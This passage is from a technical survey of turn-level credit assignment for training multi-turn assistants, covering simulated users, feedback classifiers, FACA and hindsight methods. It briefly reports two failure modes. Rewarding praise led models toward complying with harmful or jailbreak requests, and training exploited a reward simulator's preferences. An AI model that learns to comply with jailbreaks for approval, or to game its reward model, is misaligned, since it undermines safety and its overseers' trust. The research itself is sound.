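Lang and colleagues trained a small language model to teach a simulated student, and used a language model to compare finished lessons according to written principles. Their multi-turn methods clearly outperformed training on separate turns, and learning directly from the comparisons worked better than first converting them into a reward. In a simulated car dealership, one of their methods, trained only on which conversation went better, performed about as well as a method trained on the sale price.

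Deployment logs rarely contain such pairs, since few users would go through the same task twice.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

To measure credit without training a critic, a developer can apply the procedure from Zhang's survey, using a simulated user to continue the conversation many times after each reply. Wang and colleagues describe CollabLLM, a 2025 method by Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and others, as using this kind of forward sampling to estimate rewards in collaborative tasks and then training with PPO. The delayed harm of a faulty merge can then count against turn 2, but only if the simulated user checks the rows and finds the error.

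The main disadvantage is the number of continuations required. Suppose 60% of conversations end well after one reply and 45% after another. It takes about 87 continuations of each reply for the difference of 0.15 to be twice its standard error. Comparing two replies at each of six turns would take more than 1,000 continuations for one original conversation. Wang and colleagues estimate that sampling continuations to label intermediate steps takes 8 to 10 times as many samples as ordinary training. Using fewer continuations makes each estimate very noisy, but can still be useful because training averages over many turns.

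### Tracking the simulated user's state

Simulated users can also provide a measurement after every reply, which makes further continuations unnecessary. *MICA* trains emotional-support assistants in an environment called EMPA. A judge model keeps three numbers describing how much understanding, comfort and encouragement to act the simulated user still needs. At zero on all three, the user's needs are fully met. The reward for a turn is the reduction in distance from that point:

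$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t, \qquad d_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}.$$

If a reply changes the state from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the turn's reward is 2. Using the distance itself as the reward worked less well, because the distance mostly reflects the effect of earlier turns, so a poor reply to a user who already feels better would score higher than an excellent reply to one in distress.

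To compute the long-term part of its mixed advantage, *MICA* adds up these rewards from the current turn to the end of the conversation, with a discount factor of 0.95 per turn. It then compares the sums at the same turn number across four conversations with the same starting point. The immediate reward has the same weight as the long-term part.

*MICA* raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on EMPA from 15.7 to 58.2, while GRPO raised it to 28.2. For Qwen3-32B, *MICA* raised the score from 68.9 to 84.2, and GRPO raised it to 73.6. This comparison tests turn-level credit fairly directly, because GRPO used the same rewards but added them into one score for the whole conversation. A simpler method using only each turn's immediate reward brought Qwen2.5-7B to 50.3, so most of the gain over GRPO didn't depend on *MICA*'s particular mixture.

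Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, have the simulator itself report the user's state. After each reply, it updates the user's negative emotion $e_t$ and willingness to engage $w_t$, both from 0 to 100. The turn reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e_{t-1} - e_t}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{w_t - w_{t-1}}{100}.$$

If negative emotion falls from 80 to 70 and willingness to engage rises from 20 to 26, the reply earns a reward of 0.08. The training method subtracts the conversation's average turn reward from each turn's reward, then adds the result to the GRPO advantage, which depends on the user's final state. The turn rewards therefore redistribute credit among turns without changing the conversation's overall advantage.

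The scenarios included comforting someone, repairing trust after a mistake, building rapport and holding a boundary under pressure. Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 before training, meaning simulated users ended up worse off than they started. After training, it scored +22.4 with the full method, −4.9 without turn rewards, and +10.0 with turn rewards but without subtracting their average.

A change in the user's state still depends on what the user knows at the time. A confident wrong answer can calm someone immediately and harm them only later, when they act on it. *MICA*'s long-term sum can assign some of that later harm to the earlier reply if the conversation continues long enough. EIBench's turn reward captures only the immediate reaction, so later effects are left to the final score, which every turn shares.

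### How closely simulated users match real ones

All the conversation experiments described above used simulated users or opponents. If a simulated user forgives mistakes too easily or notices them too soon, the estimated advantages will be wrong for real users. Jiang and colleagues say one reason to train on deployment logs is that realistic simulators are hard to build and check.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on how well simulators agree with people. They ranked 15 language models with two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In more than 4,000 comparisons, people talked to pairs of anonymous models in the same scenarios and chose the better one. After the researchers removed each simulator's rating of its own model, the human ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The two simulators' rankings had a higher correlation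 with each other, 0.93, so agreement between simulators is weak evidence that they agree with people.

Both simulators also favoured their own models, and some of their rankings differed greatly from people's. For example, Qwen3-Max ranked Gemini 3 Flash eighth and people ranked it second, apparently because people liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together" more than the simulators did.

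Training can exploit a simulator's preferences. Qwen3-32B's score rose by 25.3 points when evaluated with Qwen3-Max, which provided the training rewards, but by only 13.1 when evaluated with DeepSeek. The smaller Qwen3-8B kept most of its improvement, gaining 44.8 points with Qwen3-Max and 40.3 with DeepSeek. In *MICA*, average EMPA scores varied by at most 2.7 points depending on which of three models acted as judge during training, but this too compares models only with one another, not with people.

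These correlations are for rankings of whole models. A simulator could rank models correctly and still react to the wrong turn, for example by responding angrily to an admission that a real user would appreciate. Testing the turn-level estimates would require giving real and simulated users the same replies at the same points in a conversation, then comparing how their reactions and final ratings changed.

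## Using the user's next message to judge the previous turn

Users react during a conversation as well as at the end of it. They thank the assistant, correct it, repeat a request or move on to the next one. A developer can classify each of these messages and use the result to score the reply that came before it. This relies on the *adjacency assumption*, which is that a user message is a reaction to the turn immediately before it. If a classifier $c$ reads the conversation up to the user's next message $u_{t+1}$, the reward for turn $t$ is

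$$r_t = c(h_t, a_t, u_{t+1}) \in \{-1, 0, +1\},$$

where the three values stand for negative feedback, no feedback and positive feedback. The method needs no session rating, critic or extra rollouts. The last turn gets no label if the user leaves without writing again.

In the spreadsheet conversation, a reasonable classifier might produce these labels:

| Turn | What the assistant did | What the user wrote next | Label |
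|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Asked which column identifies a customer | Named the column | 0 |
| 2 | Wrote the faulty merge | "Great, now add a chart" | +1 |
| 3 | Added the chart | Asked for a tidier report | 0 |
| 4 | Formatted the report | Asked why the total was so low | −1 |
| 5 | Found and admitted the error | Asked for a fix | 0 |
| 6 | Supplied a correct script | Complained about a lost afternoon | −1 |

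Only the faulty turn earns a reward, while the turns with competent formatting and the correct fix are penalized. The classifier labeled the sentiment of every message correctly, since the user was pleased when they wrote "Great" and unhappy when they complained. The errors come entirely from the assumption that each message judges the turn just before it.

### Recognizing feedback

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They gave GPT-4 nine criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and nine for dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error or asking for a revision. GPT-4 found feedback in about 13% of the conversations and labelled more than three times as many messages dissatisfied as satisfied.

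Human experts then labelled a sample for comparison. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The dissatisfaction labels were therefore less reliable, though they were more common. Shi and colleagues report that the experts agreed with one another about as well as they did with GPT-4.

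*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* divides negative feedback into four kinds: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for missing information. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. When two of them labelled the same conversations as positive, negative or neither, their agreement (kappa) was 0.74. On the same conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had identified, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback according to their labels.

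The definition of feedback also makes a large difference. These researchers counted 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards in their WildChat sample as feedback, while GPT-4 flagged fewer than 6% of the messages in Shi and colleagues' much larger sample from the same collection. This gap suggests that the two groups distinguish feedback from ordinary follow-up requests in very different ways. For example, a user who asks the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot may be dissatisfied with the plot or may be taking the next step.

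Readers can also agree with one another and still misjudge the user. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detectors against users' own reports from 107 English conversations, in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to pick out the user messages that came directly after such a reply, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

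The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes what share of the flagged messages are correctly flagged as a detector flags more messages. Guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect detector scores 100%. BERT-small is a small language model the researchers trained for the task. The outlier detector looks for messages that differ from the usual pattern.

| Text given to the detector | BERT-small | GPT-5.1, no examples | Outlier detector |
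|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assistant's reply only | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| User's next message only | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Reply and next message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| User's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

For BERT-small, the user's reaction was hardly more informative than the reply itself. GPT-5.1 did best when given the reaction alone, but even then it beat guessing by only 8 points. Many dissatisfied users had written very little. One responded to a draft Instagram profile with "SHORTER". Another had asked for "10 more" ideas, disliked the result, and wrote "5 more", which gives a reader little reason to suspect dissatisfaction.

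The dataset is small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may have raised the trained detectors' scores. Saito and colleagues labelled a message dissatisfied whenever it followed a disliked reply. The labels therefore assume that a dissatisfied message is about the reply just before it, so the study measures how well the detectors recognize dissatisfaction, not whether they assign it to the right turn.

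### Training on the labels

Shi and colleagues turned complaints into training data by using the reply before each dissatisfied message as a rejected example. GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want, then wrote a preferred reply with that summary in its instructions. The researchers trained three small models to imitate the preferred replies, then ran DPO on the pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

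Training on user feedback raised the length-adjusted win rate of one of the models, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general questions. However, training on UltraFeedback prompts, which came from instruction datasets and involved no user feedback, raised it to 32.5%. GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies in both cases, so most of the gain probably came from learning from GPT-4. For another model, Qwen 2, user feedback gave slightly worse results than UltraFeedback when GPT-4 wrote the replies (39.4% against 40.6%), but better results when Qwen 2 wrote them itself (42.6% against 38.3%).

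*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* measures the value of the label separately from the value of what the user said. In one condition, the researchers trained the model on positive and negative labels with KTO. In the others, they trained it to imitate new replies by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B with WildChat data. MT-Bench contains 80 fairly short two-turn questions, and WildBench contains longer and harder requests from real users.

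| Training of Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on the feedback labels | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to requests that drew negative feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but written after reading the feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The labels alone had little effect on Vicuna. They helped Mistral-7B, which started from much lower scores, but imitating replies to random requests helped it more. For both models, replies written after reading the feedback were better training data for MT-Bench, but worse for WildBench, than replies written without it.

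This may happen because a reply written after reading the feedback contains information missing from the original request. If a user asks for a summary and later says they wanted bullet points, training on a bulleted summary teaches the model to guess an unstated preference. The researchers suggest that this can discourage a model from closely following clear instructions, which are more common in WildBench.

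Rewarding replies that users praised can encourage a model to comply with harmful requests, even when the praise is labeled accurately and attached to the right turn. The researchers found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, and that users often praised the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS, their other dataset, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around a model's safety training.

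*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by relying mainly on complaints. It again uses the reply before the complaint as the rejected example. For the preferred example, the model in training generates a new reply from the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve. The method doesn't check that the new reply is better. After one round of DPO, the updated model generates new preferred replies for the next round.

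With about 11,000 complaints and two rounds, the WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55.1 to 58.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. When the researchers instead had the current model generate the rejected replies, using only the conversation before the complaint, the scores fell to 46.2 and 51.4, which suggests that the real rejected replies were useful.

But the rejected replies came from ChatGPT, while the preferred ones came from Qwen. The training could therefore have helped by moving Qwen away from an older model's style, regardless of what users had complained about. Repeating the training with ChatGPT replies that drew no complaint as the rejected examples would help show whether the complaints mattered.

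### A score and a correction from each message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the adjacency assumption while the assistant is in use. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's own devices and sends its requests to a model on a server. Each new request in the main conversation contains the reaction to the previous reply. A repeated question, for example, suggests that the first answer failed. A separate judge model reads the reply and the reaction and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward.

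If the judge finds a useful correction in the message, it also writes a short hint, and the model learns from how the hint changes each token's probability. For example, "You should have checked the file first" provides both a score and a hint, while "Thanks, looks good" provides only a score.

Both signals apply to the latest reply. If the assistant skipped the file check three turns earlier, the hint would train it to check the file in the latest reply, when that may no longer be useful. The judge could give a 0 when the complaint doesn't fit the latest reply, but it can't assign the penalty to the earlier turn because it scores one reply and one reaction at a time.

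OpenClaw-RL can also use program output as the reaction, such as a failed test or a command error. This output usually arrives immediately, which makes the adjacency assumption safer. The assumption can still be wrong if an earlier edit caused the test to fail.

In simulations with users from different professions, the model adapted to each user's preferences after about ten sessions. A simulated user who comments promptly on each reply is an easy case for this method, and real users may not behave that way.

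### FACA

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), to train customer-service assistants that talk to a simulated customer and use tools such as a booking database. A task succeeds if the database or other system ends up in the correct state. FACA combines this outcome with the customer's reaction to each turn. They tested what happens when the reactions are assigned to the wrong turns.

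The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the customer. Each time it replies, it writes a visible message and a private label for what the customer is doing. The assistant receives only the message, and FACA converts the label into a number:

| What the customer does | Score for the preceding turn |
|---|---:|
| Agrees to a proposed action | +1 |
| Ends the conversation with the goal met | +1 |
| Gives a requested piece of information | +1 |
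| Remains vague, or the label is invalid | 0 |
| Asks for clarification | −1 |
| Challenges a proposed solution | −1 |
| Changes their mind | −1 |

These numbers measure whether the conversation is progressing, not whether the assistant was right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a customer may challenge a correct refusal, change their mind for unrelated reasons, or supply information the assistant didn't need.

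For each request, the 8-billion-parameter model takes part in eight conversations. FACA compares the reactions at the same turn number across all the conversations that get that far. If $f_{i,t}$ is the reaction score for turn $t$ of conversation $i$, the total advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \lambda\,\frac{f_{i,t} - \text{mean}(f_{1,t}, f_{2,t}, \ldots)}{\text{std}(f_{1,t}, f_{2,t}, \ldots)}.$$

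The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage, which every turn of the conversation shares. The second applies only to turn $t$, and $\lambda = 0.5$ limits its influence. This second term is zero if only one conversation reached that turn or if all the reactions were the same.

In the earlier GRPO example, five of eight conversations succeed and the outcome advantages are +0.77 and −1.29. If six customers react positively at turn 3 and two react negatively, the reaction terms are +0.29 and −0.87 after multiplication by 0.5. A turn that drew a negative reaction in a successful conversation then receives about −0.09 instead of +0.77. A turn that drew a positive reaction in a failed conversation receives −1.00 instead of −1.29.

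The reactions also provide a signal in groups where every conversation has the same outcome. Such groups made up 39% of the training groups for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Matching turns by number is only approximate. By turn 3, one customer may be confirming their identity while another is disputing a refund, so the comparison partly measures what stage each conversation has reached.

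### Where FACA helped

Zhao and colleagues trained both sizes of Qwen3 three times with FACA and three times with outcomes alone. The reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks. The tests covered nine sets of tasks from three versions of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, including telecom and banking tasks absent from that training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the first attempt, averaged over the three runs:

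| Tasks | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Telecom, second version | 30.7 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Telecom, third version | 29.8 | 53.5 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
| Average of the other seven sets | 35.9 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| Average of all nine sets | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |

The overall gains were 5.9 and 10.2 percentage points, and FACA was ahead in every matched pair of runs. But the two telecom sets account for about 64% of the gain for the smaller model and 97% for the larger one. On one retail set, the smaller model fell from 52.2% to 43.8% with FACA.

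Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions are more informative in telecom because the customer carries out some of the steps. In one conversation, the assistant explains how to check a phone's network mode, and the customer finds that it is set to 2G only. The customer's next message shows directly whether the previous turn was useful. In an airline or retail task, more of the work happens in a database that the customer can't see.

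Another possible explanation is that FACA helped largely by teaching the assistant to hand device steps back to the customer, a general habit that could affect many turns. Some telecom tools work only from the customer's side, and the benchmark ends a conversation after too many rejected calls. In one pair of 14-billion-parameter models, the FACA model solved 73 tasks in the second telecom set that the outcome-only model failed. The outcome-only model had reached the limit on rejected calls in 68 of them.

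Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on two benchmarks with different kinds of interaction. In one of them, Pare-Bench, an assistant offers help with phone apps before the user asks. The smaller model went from solving 9 of the 143 tasks to solving 15, and the larger one went from 15 to 19. These results come from single evaluations with few successes, so they are only weak evidence that the benefit transfers.

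### Shifting the reactions by one turn

To test whether the reactions had to match their turns, Zhao and colleagues trained further versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. In one, they moved every reaction by one turn. In others, they randomized the reactions or reversed their effect. Each condition had one training run:

| Reactions used in training | Average of all nine sets | Average of the two telecom sets |
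|---|---:|---:|
| Attached to the preceding turn | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| The same, with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| None (outcome only) | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Shifted by one turn | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Randomized | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Reactions shifted by one turn were no more useful than no reactions at all, even though they came from the same kinds of conversation. This makes sense if neighbouring turns serve different purposes. A customer's annoyance at an unclear instruction is weak evidence of whether the assistant was right to ask for their phone number one turn earlier.

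Reversing the reactions did far more damage than randomizing them. The resulting model scored 15.1, down from 22.7 before reinforcement learning, even though it still received the correct outcome rewards. Late complaints also produce systematic errors. In the spreadsheet conversation, the adjacency assumption rewards the faulty merge and penalizes the repair, which is closer to a reversal than to noise. Training on many such conversations could therefore do more harm than the shifted run suggests.

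The difference between the aligned and shifted runs is much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The three outcome-only models scored between 34.4 and 34.9, and the three FACA models between 39.4 and 41.2. The smaller gap between shifted and outcome-only training could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also counted an unfinished part of the shifted model's banking test as failures. None of the comparable 8-billion-parameter models solved more than about 4% of the banking tasks, so finishing the test would probably have added less than half a point to the average. Finishing it wouldn't have affected the telecom score.

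The test moved every reaction, whereas in real logs some complaints would already be next to their cause. The customer in the test also knew the goal from the start and was instructed to push back on wrong proposals, so it reacted promptly. The experiment therefore measures the harm from moving well-timed feedback, but not how often real feedback is well timed.

Using FACA with real users would raise two further problems. People don't attach private labels to their messages, so a classifier would have to infer their reactions from the text, which Saito and colleagues' detectors struggled to do. Deployment logs also lack the groups that the normalization needs.

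### How far back feedback refers

The datasets built from real conversations don't show how often a complaint concerns an earlier turn, because their labels assign every complaint to the reply just before it. Shi and colleagues label complaints this way, and DRIFT uses their labels. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* makes the same assumption, though it acknowledges that users may want to revise earlier answers.

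Research on human conversation offers some support for the assumption. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, use the word *repair* for how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks observed in 1977 that when people signal a problem with something another person has said, they usually do so in the next turn. In 1992, Schegloff described repairs that come one turn later. One person says something, the other's answer reveals a misunderstanding, and the first person corrects it, perhaps with "No, I mean ...".

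A user who writes "No, I meant the other file" is correcting a misunderstanding. If we assume that the correction applies to the reply just before it (the adjacency assumption), we correctly identify the reply that misunderstood the request. But that reply may not deserve a penalty, because the original request may have been ambiguous. In that case, the problem began with the user's own message, one step before the assistant's reply.

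People tend to notice misunderstandings of this kind quickly because the answer doesn't fit. Many errors in an assistant's work, such as the dropped rows, stay hidden until the user relies on the result, so findings about repair in ordinary talk are weak evidence of how soon users notice such errors. The adjacency assumption is probably most reliable for misunderstandings, missing details and unwelcome formatting, which users can see as they read the reply.

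A developer could measure the distance by asking users who complain to click on the reply they mean. The share of clicks on the latest reply would show how often users are complaining about the turn just before their message. However, users may be wrong about the cause. In the spreadsheet conversation, the user might click on turn 5, where the assistant first mentioned the missing rows, and someone would have to inspect the earlier work to find the faulty merge in turn 2.

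## Comparing a reply's probability before and after the outcome is known

Position in the conversation is only a rough guide to which reply caused a complaint. Another method is to compare how often a reply appears in conversations that ended well with how often it appears in conversations generally. If it appears less often in those that ended well, it probably lowered the chance of a good ending. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) turns this comparison into exact formulas for $Q$ and the advantage.

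### Deriving the ratio from Bayes' rule

Let $R = 1$ for a good outcome and $R = 0$ for a bad one. Among the conversations that reach history $h$ and end well, $P(a \mid h, R=1)$ is the share in which the assistant gave reply $a$. Bayes' rule connects it to the policy's ordinary probability of giving that reply:

$$P(a \mid h, R=1) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)\,P(R=1 \mid h, a)}{P(R=1 \mid h)}.$$

With a score of 0 or 1, the chance of success after the reply is $Q(h,a)$, and the chance of success at that point is $V(h)$. Dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the *hindsight ratio*, in the form that Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TREEHCA*, use for language models:

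$$\rho(h,a) = \frac{P(a \mid h, R=1)}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}.$$

Suppose 60% of conversations from some point end well, but only 30% do after one particular reply. The ratio $\rho$ is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. If the policy gives this reply in 20 of 100 conversations, 6 of those 20 end well, so the reply appears in 6 of the 60 successes. That is 10%, compared with its usual 20%, which again gives a ratio of 0.5. The reply's advantage is $V(\rho - 1) = 0.6 \times (-0.5) = -0.3$.

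A ratio of 1 means the reply made no difference to the chance of success. The routine turns in Pernot and Retault's analysis all have a ratio of 1, so they get no credit no matter how many a successful conversation contains. The formula also doesn't depend on how many turns separate the reply from the outcome.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version that scores the reply in each finished conversation:

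$$A(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{P(a \mid h, R)}\right)R \;\middle|\; h, a\right].$$

In the example, a successful conversation containing the reply contributes $1 - 1/0.5 = -1$, so training penalizes the reply despite the success. Failed conversations contribute 0, and 30% of conversations with this reply succeed, so the average is again −0.3.

### When the formulas hold

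All the probabilities must describe the same policy, and that policy must have a nonzero chance of giving the reply and of succeeding. With more than two possible scores, the reply has a separate ratio for each score, and $Q$ is the average of each score multiplied by its ratio.

The second formula also requires that every score possible before the reply still be possible after it. Suppose $V = 0.6$ and one reply always leads to failure. Its true advantage is −0.6, but the formula gives 0 because every $R$ in the average is 0, so the worst replies would not be penalized.

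Harutyunyan and colleagues give similar formulas that use a later state instead of the final score. In a dialogue, the later state normally includes the whole transcript, so any reply's probability given that state is 1. A useful comparison has to leave the reply out of the later state and use only part of what came afterward, such as a user message or the final result.

The main difficulty is estimating the hindsight probabilities. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a separate model on the policy's experience to predict which action the policy took, given the situation and the outcome. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question. This is particularly hard for free text, where the same reply rarely occurs twice. For a good-or-bad outcome, the ratio contains the same information as $Q$ and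 $V$, so the derivation replaces one hard-to-estimate quantity with another.

### Asking a language model instead

A developer can add the later outcome to a language model's prompt, feed in the reply the assistant already gave, and read off the probability of each token. This takes one pass through existing text, without generating new replies or training a separate model. By contrast, ITPO uses a log-ratio between two copies of a model, which requires training one copy on the outcomes.

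Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as the later information. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), gives the model the original conversation plus a note that introduces the next message as "a future user message" and asks the model to use it as a guide. If $o$ is that message and $y_i$ is token $i$ of the original reply, the token's advantage is

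$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid h_t, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid h_t, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before that token. If the extra information lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its advantage is −1.39. If it doubles the probability, the advantage is +0.69. OpenClaw-RL makes a similar comparison with a hint written by a judge, whereas SDPO uses the message itself.

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet," and the user objects that they wanted YES or NO only. With the objection in the prompt, the model should be more likely to stop after "YES". Training can therefore discourage the extra words without discouraging the answer, whereas a single penalty for the whole reply would discourage both.

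### Training on real follow-up messages

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which Shi and colleagues built from ChatGPT logs. The conversations contained about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of a history, a reply and the user's next message. The table shows the results for two of the models. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the ArenaHard column covers difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

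| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |

The smaller model improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse on the hard prompts. The researchers had also used this model to choose the learning rate. The larger model improved on all three tests with WildFeedback, which is weighted towards conversations containing feedback, but less consistently with unselected conversations. The two Olmo models in the study gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval.

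Simply imitating the logged replies can't explain these gains, because it lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Training on follow-up messages taken from other conversations would be a more revealing control, because it would show how much of the improvement depends on matching each message to its reply, as the shifted reactions did for FACA.

The logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models being trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their objective. The messages came from real users, but language models judged the responses on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would prefer the trained assistants.

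The researchers tested personalization with simulated users. After 50 interactions, a version of Qwen3-4B trained for a user who liked brief, casual answers beat the original model in over 85% of comparisons. Qwen3-8B played this user and also judged the comparisons. As the user, it was instructed to comment only on whether the assistant's response matched the preferences, so every message concerned the reply just before it.

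### What happens with an irrelevant message

If a user changes the subject, the next message should have little effect on the previous reply's probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined this by colouring the tokens of example replies by their advantages. In one example, the assistant had drafted a friendly work email. When the user next asked for a formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large negative advantages. When the user instead asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout. Some other changes of subject produced weakly positive advantages, mostly on tokens the model had been unsure about.

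The examples suggest that SDPO, unlike a fixed penalty for every complaint, can ignore an obvious change of subject. A late complaint is harder to handle because it concerns the same task. In the spreadsheet conversation, the assistant formats the report, and the user then asks why the total is so low. With that question in the prompt, the model might explain the total in its report. The original formatting would then become less likely, even though the error was in the merge three messages earlier.

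### Using the final result

Two methods apply this idea to later outcomes, in tasks where success can be checked automatically. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HCAPO, which puts the successful final state into the prompt and scores every action that led to it. The score $p^H$ is a geometric mean of the action's token probabilities, so that long actions don't automatically score lower than short ones.

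The exact hindsight ratio would divide an action's hindsight score by the action's probability without the outcome. HCAPO instead divides it by the average hindsight score of all actions in the same episode. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out that an action can therefore score well under HCAPO because it was already likely. Their method, RELACE, scores each action with and without the final result, then takes the ratio of the two scores before normalizing.

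The difference can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose an episode contains only these two:

| Action | Score before | Score after | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight before clipping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Surprising step | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

HCAPO's average score is 0.75, so it gives the routine step the larger weight. RELACE's ratios are 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so it gives the surprising step more weight. It then limits the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2.

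Both methods multiply the weight by the discounted final reward, compare the result with those of other actions, and add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. HCAPO compares actions at the same step number, while RELACE compares actions from similar situations. In successful episodes, both discard any negative hindsight adjustment, so they can't lower an unhelpful action's advantage below its GRPO value.

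Hindsight weights also do little to locate errors in failed episodes. If the final reward is 0, multiplying it by any hindsight weight still gives 0. An action may then score worse than similar actions in successful episodes, but the weights don't help a developer who is tracing a complaint distinguish the mistake that caused the failure from the harmless steps around it.

### Results on tasks with checkable answers

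Tan and colleagues and Chakrabarti and Indurthi tested their methods on ALFWorld and WebShop, the household and shopping simulations also used for VETTA. GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares actions taken from the same state, serves as a baseline in both papers. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO, as reported in the HCAPO paper | 77.6% | 66.1% |
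| GRPO, as reported in the RELACE paper | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO, as reported in the HCAPO paper | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, as reported in the RELACE paper | 94.3% | 78.4% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| RELACE | 97.7% | 82.3% |

The HCAPO paper reports a lead over GRPO of 13.8 points on ALFWorld and 7.7 on WebShop, but a lead over GiGPO of only about 1 point or less. HCAPO's WebShop result is also slightly below the GRPO figure in the RELACE paper. Both papers took their GRPO figures from earlier work, and those figures differ by about as much as some of the claimed improvements.

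Chakrabarti and Indurthi isolate the benefit of using the original probability more directly, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop. The success rate was 73.8% for GiGPO, 75.8% with hindsight scores alone, and 79.4% for full RELACE. The standard deviation across runs was 2.3 points for GiGPO and 2.7 for RELACE. RELACE also used a discount factor of 0.6, compared with 0.95 for GiGPO, so hindsight may not explain all of RELACE's gain over GiGPO.

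Scoring the actions took about 8% of training time in both papers. Tan and colleagues also tested HCAPO on questions that require searches. It averaged 48.3% correct answers, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO. Neither paper includes a conversation with a user. WebShop provides a written shopping request, but a program checks whether the purchase matches it.

### Where to attach the hindsight

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, compared different kinds of later information on the same two simulations. A second copy of the model, the teacher, receives this information and scores the agent's actions. Their method, SERL, then adjusts the GRPO advantage $A$ with a weight

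$$w = \text{clip}\left(e^{\,\text{sgn}(A)\Delta}\right),$$

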